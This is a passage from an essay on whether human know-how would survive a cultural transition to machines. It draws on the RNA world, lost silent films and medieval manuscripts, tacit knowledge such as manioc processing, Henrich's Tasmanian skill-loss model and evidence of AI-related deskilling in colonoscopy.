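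In *Modern metabolism as a palimpsest of the RNA world*, Benner, Ellington and Tauer (1989) worked backwards from features of living cells to try to reconstruct the last organism whose only genetically encoded enzymes were RNA. They called it the "breakthrough organism". In their reconstruction, it already had a complex metabolism, could form bonds between carbon atoms, and probably stored its genes in DNA. The title compares modern metabolism to a palimpsest, a manuscript that still shows traces of an older text scraped off before the new one was written.

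Some of the traces are coenzymes, small molecules that many protein enzymes need in order to work. Several of the most important contain nucleotides or pieces of them. Goldman and Kacar recount Harold White's 1976 proposal that these coenzymes were once the working parts of RNA enzymes and stayed in place when protein replaced the rest. *Non-Watson–Crick RNA synthesis suited to origin functions* calculates that 35% of more than 4,000 listed enzymes still depend on an organic helper molecule, and that the share is over 80% for some types, such as enzymes that move electrons between molecules.

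White's proposal is plausible, but Goldman and Kacar themselves call the supporting evidence thin. A nucleotide component also doesn't prove that something is ancient. *Can the origin of biosynthetic routes be explained* gives the example of vitamin C, which organisms make using a nucleotide compound. Vitamin C has a key role in making collagen, and organisms could not make collagen until there was free oxygen, so this use of a nucleotide must have come later.

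The ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, is a stronger case. *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* ranks it among the cell's most ancient machinery. It contains many proteins, but RNA carries out the central reaction. Cairns-Smith's comparison with a stone arch suggests why this has lasted. Once the builder removes the scaffolding from an arch, each stone depends on the others. Every protein in a cell depends on the ribosome, so a change that disrupted it would disrupt everything else. The ribosome's RNA may have survived because life could not do without it long enough to replace it, whether or not a protein could do the job better.

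Little else remains. *The Moon-Forming Impact and the Autotrophic Origin of Life* counts only 21 known RNA enzymes across all life, which carry out just a few kinds of reaction. If Benner and colleagues are right about the breakthrough organism, evolution dropped most of its RNA enzymes, but cells kept performing the same reactions with proteins. No one has found a natural cell with an RNA enzyme that can copy RNA, though an RNA world would seem to need one. Researchers have made such enzymes in the laboratory, perhaps rediscovering them after nearly four billion years.

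Competition from proteins may not explain all of RNA's decline. *The Ribosome Challenge to the RNA World* describes experiments in which RNA could catalyse more kinds of reactions when iron replaced magnesium in the absence of oxygen. The early Earth had plenty of dissolved iron and hardly any oxygen. When oxygen later built up and removed the iron from the water, RNA may have lost some of its abilities even where no protein was competing with it.

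The RNA case therefore supports the claim that a takeover removes most of the old machinery, but it gives no evidence that life was worse off as a result. We know of nothing useful that RNA organisms did that modern cells can't do, though if there was something, we would probably have no way of knowing.

### Whether culture can escape its human hosts

In both of these accounts, the newcomer replaced the old system only once it could manage without it. The opening section described the objection that culture can never do this, because genes keep it "on a leash", as Lumsden and Wilson put it. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, the 2014 paper that Tyler attacked, bases its argument on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

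w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here *z* is the value of the trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar means an average. The first term on the right is positive when those with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second covers changes during transmission, such as copying mistakes. For culture, *w* measures how much a person influences later learners, so a celibate teacher with a hundred pupils has high cultural fitness and no genetic fitness. If pupils copy the teacher's celibacy, those who are choosier about what they copy will have more children. Genes for choosiness then spread, which shifts culture back towards traits that raise genetic fitness.

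The mechanism is probably real, but the equation can't show that it always prevails, because the equation holds for any population, whichever way the trait is moving. It also doesn't specify how strong the pull is or how quickly it acts. The argument also assumes that culture will always need human learners. Tyler's example of the Hawaiian birds that parasites seem to have wiped out suggests that selection can fail to save a host population. He also quotes Peter Richerson, who doubted that genes could be in sole control if culture is driving genetic evolution.

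In Cairns-Smith's theory, while clay did all the copying, selection would have removed any clay that wasted resources on useless organic molecules. That constraint ended when the molecules could copy themselves and build what they needed. Culture could be similarly constrained only for as long as it needs people to carry it.

If machine culture replaced people as a parasite replaces its host, the loss would be severe. When a Hawaiian bird species died out, the malaria parasite preserved none of the bird's genetic information. But an organism living inside another can also merge with it. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria. Many of the bacterial genes moved into the host's DNA, and only 37 remain in the mitochondria. This transfer was possible because both partners used DNA. Machines and people can share culture through written language, but they have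 no common medium for genes.

### American silent films

In human history, catalogues sometimes make it possible to count what disappeared. Silent film is a useful example because sound film replaced it quickly. *The Jazz Singer*, the first feature film with synchronised speech, opened in October 1927, and by 1930 the big American studios had almost stopped making silent features.

*The Survival of American Silent Feature Films* (2013), a survey by the historian David Pierce for the Library of Congress, counts 10,919 features released between 1912 and 1929. Only 1,575 (14%) survive complete in their original version on 35-millimetre film, the format cinemas used. Another 1,174 (11%) are complete, but only as foreign versions or in formats with a poorer picture, and 562 (5%) have parts missing. The other 7,608 (70%) have no known copy.

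Sound did not destroy these films directly. Studios used nitrate film, which decays and burns fiercely. In 1937 a fire in a New Jersey vault destroyed most of Fox's silent films. Studios also scrapped old prints for their silver, and in 1948 Universal deliberately destroyed its remaining silent films.

Early sound films help to separate these causes. The studios kept using nitrate until about 1950, but most of the major studios' sound features from the 1930s survive. The main difference is that sound films could still earn money, first in cinemas and later on television, so somebody had a reason to store and copy them. Hardly anyone would pay to see a silent film in 1935. Sound took away the reason to look after silent films, and fire and decay destroyed many of them over several decades.

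Sound cannot be blamed for all 7,608 losses, though. Studios had treated films as disposable well before 1927, because a feature made most of its money soon after its release. Many films from the 1910s were probably lost before sound arrived. Nobody recorded the date and cause of each loss, so we cannot tell how many films would have survived if silent cinema had faded out over thirty years.

Of the 3,311 films that survive at least in part, 886 were found abroad. Many survived because the studios that owned them could not reach them.

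The craft of film-making survived the change to sound much better than the silent films did. Directors of sound films kept the lighting, the editing and many of the stars. They briefly lost the moving camera, because early microphones picked up its noise and crews had to shut it in a soundproof booth. Within a few years engineers had built quieter housings that let the camera move again. The people who knew how to use a moving camera were still working, so nobody had to rediscover the technique.

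Most of the missing films were probably routine, and their loss matters mainly to people who value them for their own sake. But popular films were lost too. Only a handful of the roughly 40 films made by Theda Bara, one of the biggest stars of the 1910s, survive.

### Medieval manuscripts

Print replaced manuscripts much more slowly. Printing with movable type began in Europe in the 1450s, and scribes went on copying books by hand for generations. There is no full list of medieval stories, so in *Forgotten books*, Mike Kestemont, Folgert Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated the losses with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed.

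The method uses the rarest surviving works to estimate how many have been lost, because if many works barely survived, many others were probably lost. If *f*₁ works survive in exactly one manuscript and *f*₂ in exactly two, then at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) have vanished completely. For example, if 100 works survive in one manuscript and 50 in two, at least 100 more have probably disappeared.

Kestemont and colleagues applied this to tales of chivalry and heroism in Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish. They counted 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts, and estimated that there were once about 1,170 works in 40,614 manuscripts. By these estimates, 91% of the manuscripts have been lost, but only 32% of the works.

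Works survived at a higher rate than manuscripts because most works had several copies. Suppose each copy had an independent 9% chance of survival. A work with one copy would have a 9% chance, a work with ten copies 61%, and a work with 35 copies, roughly the average, 96%. If every work had had 35 copies, only about 4% would have disappeared. The actual loss was much higher because some works had many copies and others had very few. Kestemont and colleagues think this unevenness explains some of the differences in survival between languages. They estimate that 81% of Irish works survive but only 38% of English ones, and they found copies were spread more evenly among works in Irish and Icelandic literature.

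These figures include every cause of loss over many centuries. Manuscripts burned, rotted or went to bookbinders, who cut them up for the parchment, and the closing of the English monasteries under Henry VIII scattered whole libraries. Kestemont and colleagues do not say how much of the loss was due to print. A printed edition made the old manuscript easier to throw away, but it also gave the text a protection that unprinted stories lacked, by putting it into hundreds of new copies. William Caxton printed Thomas Malory's *Le Morte Darthur* in 1485, and readers knew it only from printed books until a manuscript turned up at Winchester College in 1934.

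The 70% loss of films and the 32% loss of stories are hard to compare, because Pierce checked a list of known titles, while Kestemont and colleagues made a statistical estimate. Films and parchment also decay in different ways, so we would need other evidence to tell whether faster replacement itself increases the loss.

### The closest match for machines

Human DNA is in roughly the same position as Cairns-Smith's clay. Organisms that depend on DNA made the machines, but the machines contain none and would not need it once they could maintain themselves. Databases already hold many human genome sequences, though nobody can yet work out everything a sequence does in a body from the sequence alone. Written culture is more like a manuscript that is later printed, because machines can easily copy it and store it in many places.

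For culture as a whole, a transition to machines would most resemble RNA giving way to DNA and protein. Machines developed inside human culture and in its service. They can copy its stored information directly, but they often perform tasks in their own way. Early chess programs relied on openings and rules of thumb from human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and rediscovered many of the openings that people had worked out over centuries.

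Chess strategy is unusually easy to rediscover, because every game produces a clear result and a program can play millions of them. A village might need decades to find out whether a new rule for sharing water works in a drought, and a bad rule could ruin the village. Machines could try the rule in a simulation first, but only if they already knew enough about villages and droughts to build a good one.

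The information that survives may not be the most valuable. All life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and Cairns-Smith thought right-handed ones would have done just as well. One common ancestor happened to use the left-handed kind, and everything since has depended on it. A machine civilisation could similarly keep the 60-minute hour, because so much software depends on it, and lose a farming method that somebody will need.

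Tyler therefore has good support for expecting a takeover to destroy most of the old carriers and many of their particular ways of working. There is much weaker support for his further claim that a lot of valuable information would be lost with them. The biological cases can't show this, and silent film shows it only in part. The films do suggest how such a loss could happen without hostility or sudden disaster, since their owners simply lost interest while the only copies decayed. Machines might have better reasons to keep what they inherit. But much of what people know how to do has never existed as an object that someone could copy, like a film or a manuscript.

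## Knowledge that people use but have not written down

AI companies have already trained their models on a large part of what people have put online. If human know-how does not pass to machines by default, most of the loss should therefore be in knowledge that nobody has recorded, like the baker's habit of using less water on damp days. The third premise depends on how much useful knowledge is unrecorded, and on whether machines can acquire it without anyone writing it down.

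### Why knowledge goes unrecorded

Some knowledge is unwritten because nobody has bothered to record it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, an essay on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), retells the book's story of an Aboriginal group in Australia facing a severe drought. Only the oldest man, Paralji, had lived through the last one, and he remembered where his own elders had told him to find water. He could have dictated directions to the waterholes in a few minutes, and one visitor could have written them down.

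Other knowledge is much harder to dictate. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep it upright, and an explanation would not help a beginner much. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this tacit knowledge in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Their definition includes both knowledge that could be written down, such as where Paralji's waterholes are, and knowledge that could not, such as how a cyclist balances.

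A practice is causally opaque if it works but its users do not know why. People can often describe such a practice fully. The risk is that someone with the description will drop a step that looks pointless.

Some knowledge belongs to no single person. Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science*, point out that people store knowledge in social structures, artefacts and their surroundings as well as in brains. A surgeon and the technician who sterilises the hospital's instruments may not know how to do each other's work. Interviews with both would produce a good account of each job, but might still miss that the technician phones the surgeon when a tray looks wrong.

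Institutions can also use information that nobody in them has collected. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in describing prices as summaries of economic relations too complex for anyone to track. When flour becomes more expensive, a baker uses less of it without needing to know that the harvest failed. But prices leave out most of the detail, so a machine that inherited every past price would still lack what the farmers knew about their fields. Similarly, Mesoudi and colleagues note that people can rarely work out how a complex object was made just by examining it, at least without arriving at a substantially different technique. A bow kept in a museum may therefore not be enough to recover the method used to make it.

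### Manioc

Henrich's best-known example of causal opacity is manioc, also called cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe to eat. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

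Suppose a woman saves time by only boiling the roots. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that a large dose of cyanide causes, so everyone feels fine. But some of the poison remains, and after years of eating it her family may develop swollen necks or damaged nerves. By then nobody is likely to connect the illness with the change in her cooking. Her neighbours could not have warned her either, because people who have always processed manioc properly have rarely seen cyanide poisoning.

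Henrich also describes a historical test. In the early seventeenth century the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without the methods for processing it. The crop spread widely because it grows well in poor, dry soil. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning was still a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups have developed effective methods of their own, but these are spreading slowly.

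Maize had a similar history. Ancient Mexicans soaked it with ground-up burnt seashells, which prevented a vitamin deficiency, but Europeans adopted the crop without the soaking. Slate Star Codex cites official figures that three million Americans became ill as a result and up to 100,000 died. Scientists did not identify the vitamins involved until 1937.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan women process manioc on faith. The early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. To understand the last step, a two-day wait, they asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on. She told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, both of which Tukanoans like, and that it takes time but no effort. Mercier and Morin accept that people may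 have acquired this taste because everyone around them already made bread that way. They suggest offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait to see which they prefer.

If they are right, the women have a good reason for waiting, but not the one that matters for their health. This would make the practice vulnerable in a different way. A food company could ask why they wait, hear that it is for the flavour, add a sourdough flavouring and sell the bread two days sooner. Its customers would be satisfied, but they would have lost a protection they didn't know about.

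Commercial pressure led people to take shortcuts in processing cassava in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, studied villages in the Bandundu region, where women used to soak bitter cassava roots for four or five nights. After a new highway connected the region to the capital in 1975, traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because softer ones broke up in the lorries. Women who needed money quickly often cut the soaking to one or two nights. In the dry season, most families often ate these briefly soaked roots themselves. The region had many cases of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, and an earlier survey had linked it to the shortcuts.

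These women knew that badly soaked roots could make people sick within hours, but they took the risk because they were very poor. Even a careful cook would have found it hard to judge its size. Banea and colleagues had two local women make flour using several shortcuts, then measured the poison that remained. The safe level is 10 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram. Flour from roots soaked for one night and pounded into small pieces contained 26, and flour made after two nights of soaking contained 185. The extra night left more poison because the softer pieces dried quickly in the sun, and the main poisonous compound almost stops breaking down once the pieces are dry.

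In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, where nobody had reported an outbreak of konzo, women treated four nights as an absolute minimum. Their staple food, a steamed paste called chikwangue, needs soft roots, so they could not take the shortcut without changing what they ate. Banea and colleagues think that less severe poverty helped too. They suggested that the advice for Bandundu could be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

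Chemists can now explain what most of these steps do, and their explanations are public, so the knowledge of how to process manioc would probably reach the machines. Practices that no chemist has studied are more worrying, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Improvement without understanding

People are good at preserving practices they do not understand, because they tend to copy more than they need to. Mesoudi and colleagues describe experiments in which a child watches an adult tap a tool into a hole in a transparent box, then use the tool to unlock the box and take out a reward. Children copy the tapping even though it does nothing, whereas chimpanzees copy only the actions that help.

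In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether a technology can also improve without its makers understanding it better. They built a wheel with a weight on each of its four spokes and rolled it down a sloping track about a metre long. Participants moved the weights to try to make the wheel go as fast as possible. Each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. The speed depended on how easily the wheel turned and how well it started. It turned more easily if the weights were near the axle, and started better if its centre of mass was above the axle and slightly forward of it. Moving a weight outwards could improve the start but make the wheel harder to turn.

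Students in Lille, France, formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person. Each student also predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. The average number of correct predictions hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.5. With three possible answers, guessing would have given 3.3.

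In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This made no clear difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle tried a narrower range of wheels. They became better at predicting the effect of that principle but worse at predicting the effect of the other.

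Anyone who wants to save a craft should therefore record what its practitioners do before relying on their explanations. The settings alone were enough to keep the wheel improving, whereas the explanations sometimes misled people. But the students learned each wheel's speed immediately, while a manioc cook might take years to discover a mistake. The students also seem to have had some useful intuitions, since many of their wheels had the centre of mass in a sensible place even though they did poorly when asked to predict the results.

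People who make something for a living might understand it much better than students understand a wheel they have just seen for the first time. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) studied this among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who use bows every day. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to pull or the string sat further from the wood. The team then compared the answers with engineering research.

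The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older makers did not understand more than younger ones. Harris concluded that causal understanding and blind inheritance both play a part, and that researchers should stop treating them as rival explanations. Boyd also worked on the wheel experiment, so he was partly qualifying his own earlier result. The makers' partial understanding makes the transfer problem smaller than Henrich's manioc story suggests. An interviewer could get sound reasons for part of a Hadza bow's design, but would need to copy the rest exactly in case it mattered.

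### The know-how of weapons designers

Modern science depends on unwritten knowledge too. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons requires both textbook physics and know-how that exists only in people. If the designers stopped working and nobody learned from them, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

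Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took countries to copy the first bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and a detailed description from a spy, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the original project. Some of the Soviet delay was due to rebuilding after a devastating war, so we cannot tell how much was due to missing know-how.

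MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some of which ran to a million lines, had not removed the need for human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling quickly as they retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this as an opportunity for disarmament, and many people would count the loss of this knowledge as a gain. But the same process could deprive a profession of know-how that everyone wants to keep, even if all its documents survived.

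### What machines have picked up so far

Scientific papers leave out a lot of what their authors know. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) explains that theoretical physics papers routinely omit steps that experts find obvious or that nobody can state cleanly, and that researchers learn these steps through practice and conversation. It proposes testing whether AI models can reconstruct the missing reasoning, since a correct final answer does not show that they can. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results from a test of hands-on laboratory know-how that used unpublished questions. Every model beat the 63% baseline for a strong PhD-level expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

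Models have more trouble with local knowledge, especially in languages with little written material online. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents 296 questions on topics such as kinship, food, funerals and proverbs, prepared with native speakers of Igbo, a Nigerian language with about 30 million speakers. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. In a multiple-choice test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.0% correctly in English but only 46.1% in Igbo. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.1 percentage points lower in Igbo than in English.

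The team also asked 59 of the questions without offering any choices, and had a native speaker mark the answers. Most models gave culturally poor answers, even in English. They had apparently been able to pick the right option without being able to explain the custom, so a score of 99% is not evidence of complete mastery. These models were already old when the study came out in October 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do.

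Studies of other South Asian and Indigenous cultures found similar weaknesses. In *TALES* (2025), models averaged 77% on questions about Indian culture in English, and about 17 percentage points lower in Indian languages. They also misrepresented customs in their stories, even customs they could answer direct questions about. *ELR-1000* (2025) found that without background information, most model translations of recipes from endangered Indian languages were unusable. Providing this information improved the translations considerably, but human translations were still better. Gemini kept adding a chopping board to the recipes, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

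Farrell and colleagues argue that large models reproduce patterns that hold on average, so they tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. The mistake fits this pattern, since most online recipes assume a chopping board. A reader who had never seen one of these kitchens would have no reason to doubt the translation, so the error could easily replace the original practice in the record.

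There seem to be two separate problems, language and missing information. Gemini's small drop on the Igbo questions suggests that better models can largely solve the language problem. On missing information, *From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested did substantially better on Bengali folk traditions, cooking and dialects when given some context, as *ELR-1000* found with recipes. The models could use local knowledge once they had it, but somebody had to provide it, which supports the premise that such knowledge does not pass to machines by default.

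### Learning what nobody has stated

However, machines can learn things from people's behaviour that nobody has explained. English speakers say "a big red ball" and would find "a red big ball" odd, though few of them could state the rule. Language models learned the right order because people follow the rule when they write.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for professional skill. The study used 700 short exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake in mathematics. Expert teachers had already written how they would respond to each mistake. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples, along with novice tutors' responses, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed in deciding what to say.

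The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Some received the steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the exchanges, some received three steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and others received no guidance. Each group had between 85 and 99 people, who responded to five mistakes. Novices who received GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who received the steps from the interviews. GPT-4o's steps mainly captured how the experts spoke to pupils, which the experts apparently could not describe fully.

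This is strong evidence that putting knowledge into words is less of an obstacle than Polanyi's remark suggests. But tutoring is an easy case. A tutor's skill consists largely of choosing words, so the experts' responses were already text that a model could process. The scores might also partly reflect GPT-4o's biases, because it rated the responses, with experienced tutors rating a sample as a check.

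Much less of a potter's skill ends up in text. Video can capture her movements and timing, and engineers can record people as they guide a robot through a task. But a film does not show how hard she presses or how the clay feels when it is too dry. A camera running for several days would record every step of preparing manioc, including the wait, and a machine could copy the procedure without understanding it. Machines can therefore often acquire tacit and opaque practices if somebody records them in enough detail, but this takes effort that people are unlikely to make for a practice they do not know is valuable.

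The knowledge that groups share may be the hardest for machines to acquire. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations within small, closed groups of experts, which language models currently cannot join. Collins and Thorne also think that much of these models' apparent progress comes from people writing down and formalising what they used to say to one another. Cho and colleagues' result counts against a strong version of this view, because their model found something in the experts' behaviour that interviews had not revealed, although it needed a record of that behaviour to do so.

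Recording more conversations could still miss some of this knowledge, because people do not speak freely to everyone. Because the subject was taboo, few women in Bandundu admitted in individual interviews that their families ate badly soaked manioc. Banea and colleagues learned how common this was by talking to women in groups and spending days watching them work.

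## How skills disappear when fewer people practise them

Unrecorded know-how lasts only as long as people keep learning it from one another, and most learners end up a little less skilled than the person they copied. A skill therefore needs enough learners for a few exceptional ones to make up for the rest. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modelled how many learners are needed. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost useful tools, but his model also applies to skills that people hand over to machines.

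### Henrich's model

Suppose *N* people learn to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker. The typical learner ends up worse than the net-maker by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. But learners' results vary by an amount β, and a few do better than the net-maker through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of these learners.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. If the most common level of skill is *a*, the average is *a* + βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of *N* people will on average reach *a* + β(ε + ln *N*), which is β ln *N* above the average. The people who copy the best net-maker then fall short by α − βε on average. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives the change in average skill, Δz̄, from one generation to the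 next:

Δz̄ = β ln *N* − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Average skill stays the same when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − ε. The critical number of learners is therefore:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − ε)

The skill needs about 616 learners to be maintained if α/β is 7, and about 4,550 if it is 9. With fewer learners, each generation is on average less skilled than the last, even though everyone copies the best person available.

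Variation in learners' mistakes helps preserve a skill. If every learner made the same mistake, β would be close to zero, and no realistic number of learners could preserve the skill.

Henrich's assumptions are crude, since real learners can't always tell who is best or persuade that person to teach them. He showed that if people copy their parents some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. He did not measure α or β for any real craft, so 616 and 4,550 only illustrate the arithmetic. In the formula, a declining skill also keeps getting worse at the same rate forever, whereas Henrich expected the decline to stop once people had settled for a simpler technique that was easier to copy.

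### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimated that each skill had about 800 learners, assuming that men and women learned different skills and leaving out children and older people. Under his formula, a population of that size would slowly improve at any skill with α/β below about 7.3 and get worse at harder ones.

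Archaeologists have found some evidence of a decline. Seven thousand years ago, people at a site called Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago it was one for every 15, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappeared from sites all over Tasmania about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, however, became somewhat finer over the same period. Henrich thought his model explained this mixture, because a group with too few learners to maintain complex skills can still improve simple ones.

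He also argued that chance alone does not explain why small populations lose complex skills. The few people who know a technique may die before teaching it, but such accidents should not affect complex skills more than simple ones, and over thousands of years somebody would have reinvented the useful ones. In his model, individuals can reinvent a skill many times without restoring it for good, because the population still has too few learners to maintain it.

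Much of this evidence is disputed. Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich answered that seal bones continue in the record long after fish bones stop, but he accepted that Tasmanians might never have fished and said his argument did not depend on it. Other archaeologists thought Tasmanians had sensibly given up things they did not need, since seals were plentiful and grease on the skin may keep out the cold better than clothes. In reply, Henrich pointed to the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate and had sewn capes, fishing nets and bone-tipped arrows. Each arrow took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian technology was adequate for the way Tasmanians lived. His later work linked the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools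 to the risk of running short of food and to how often they moved camp, rather than to population size.

Comparing Tasmania with the mainland may also overstate how much the Tasmanians lost. Henrich himself wrote that they had "lost, or never developed" the missing tools, and mainlanders may have invented some of these after the seas rose. Henrich found a failure to develop tools just as puzzling as their loss. It is puzzling for a theory of invention, but it isn't evidence of loss. That evidence comes mostly from the bone tools and the warm clothing that people probably made with them.

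In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues argued against the general idea that population size explains how complex a culture's technology is. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they concluded that archaeologists have no data showing that population size directly affects the rate of innovation, and that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the models' predictions. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) extended the criticism to other changes in Stone Age technology. Henrich and others replied that the critics had ignored findings linking population size to innovation. The model also has some experimental support. In 2013 Maxime Derex, who later ran the wheel experiment, had groups of 2 to 16 people make arrowheads and fishing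 nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net design.

The critics have the stronger case about the Stone Age, because nobody can count the learners and many other things changed at the same time. But the argument about machines depends only on a much weaker claim, that a hard skill gets worse when too few people learn it. Read's criticism and the 2016 papers give little reason to doubt that.

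### Few learners in a large population

In Henrich's formula, *N* is the number of people learning a skill, and the size of the surrounding population makes no difference. A country of 50 million people in which 50 are learning to build church organs has the same *N* for that skill as an island with 50 learners. With 50 learners, only skills with α/β below about 4.5 would hold steady.

Automation could affect all three quantities in the formula. *N* falls if employers stop hiring beginners, and α rises if the beginners they do hire learn less from their work. β could fall if everyone takes advice from the same machine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made people's answers more alike. Each person became more accurate, but groups who had worked with AI were much less effective than groups who had not. In Henrich's model,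 such a group would have fewer unusually good performers for the next generation to copy.

There are some signs that *N* is falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that from late 2022 to mid-2026 the number of US workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI but rose by about 10% in all other jobs, though AI may not be the only cause. A fall of this size seems to matter little by itself under the formula. The change in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of *N*, so losing 11% of the learners lowers it by only 0.12β, and losing half lowers it by 0.69β. An occupation with hundreds of thousands of beginners could lose most of them before a skill of ordinary difficulty was in danger.

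Changes in how well each person learns could matter sooner. If α/β rises from 7 to 8, the critical number goes from 616 to about 1,670. Good teaching or a detailed recording would lower α/β, and a fall from 7 to 4.5 would reduce the critical number to about 50. An AI that taught people well could therefore keep a human skill going with far fewer learners than it needs now. Researchers have started to test whether AI currently helps or hinders learning.

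### Doctors who already have the skill

The most widely reported study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), examined 19 doctors at four Polish centres who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived with their unaided work in the three months after.

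Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

However, even with the AI on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues took this to mean that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But something else may have lowered detection both with and without the AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies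 in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they do most of the examination. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

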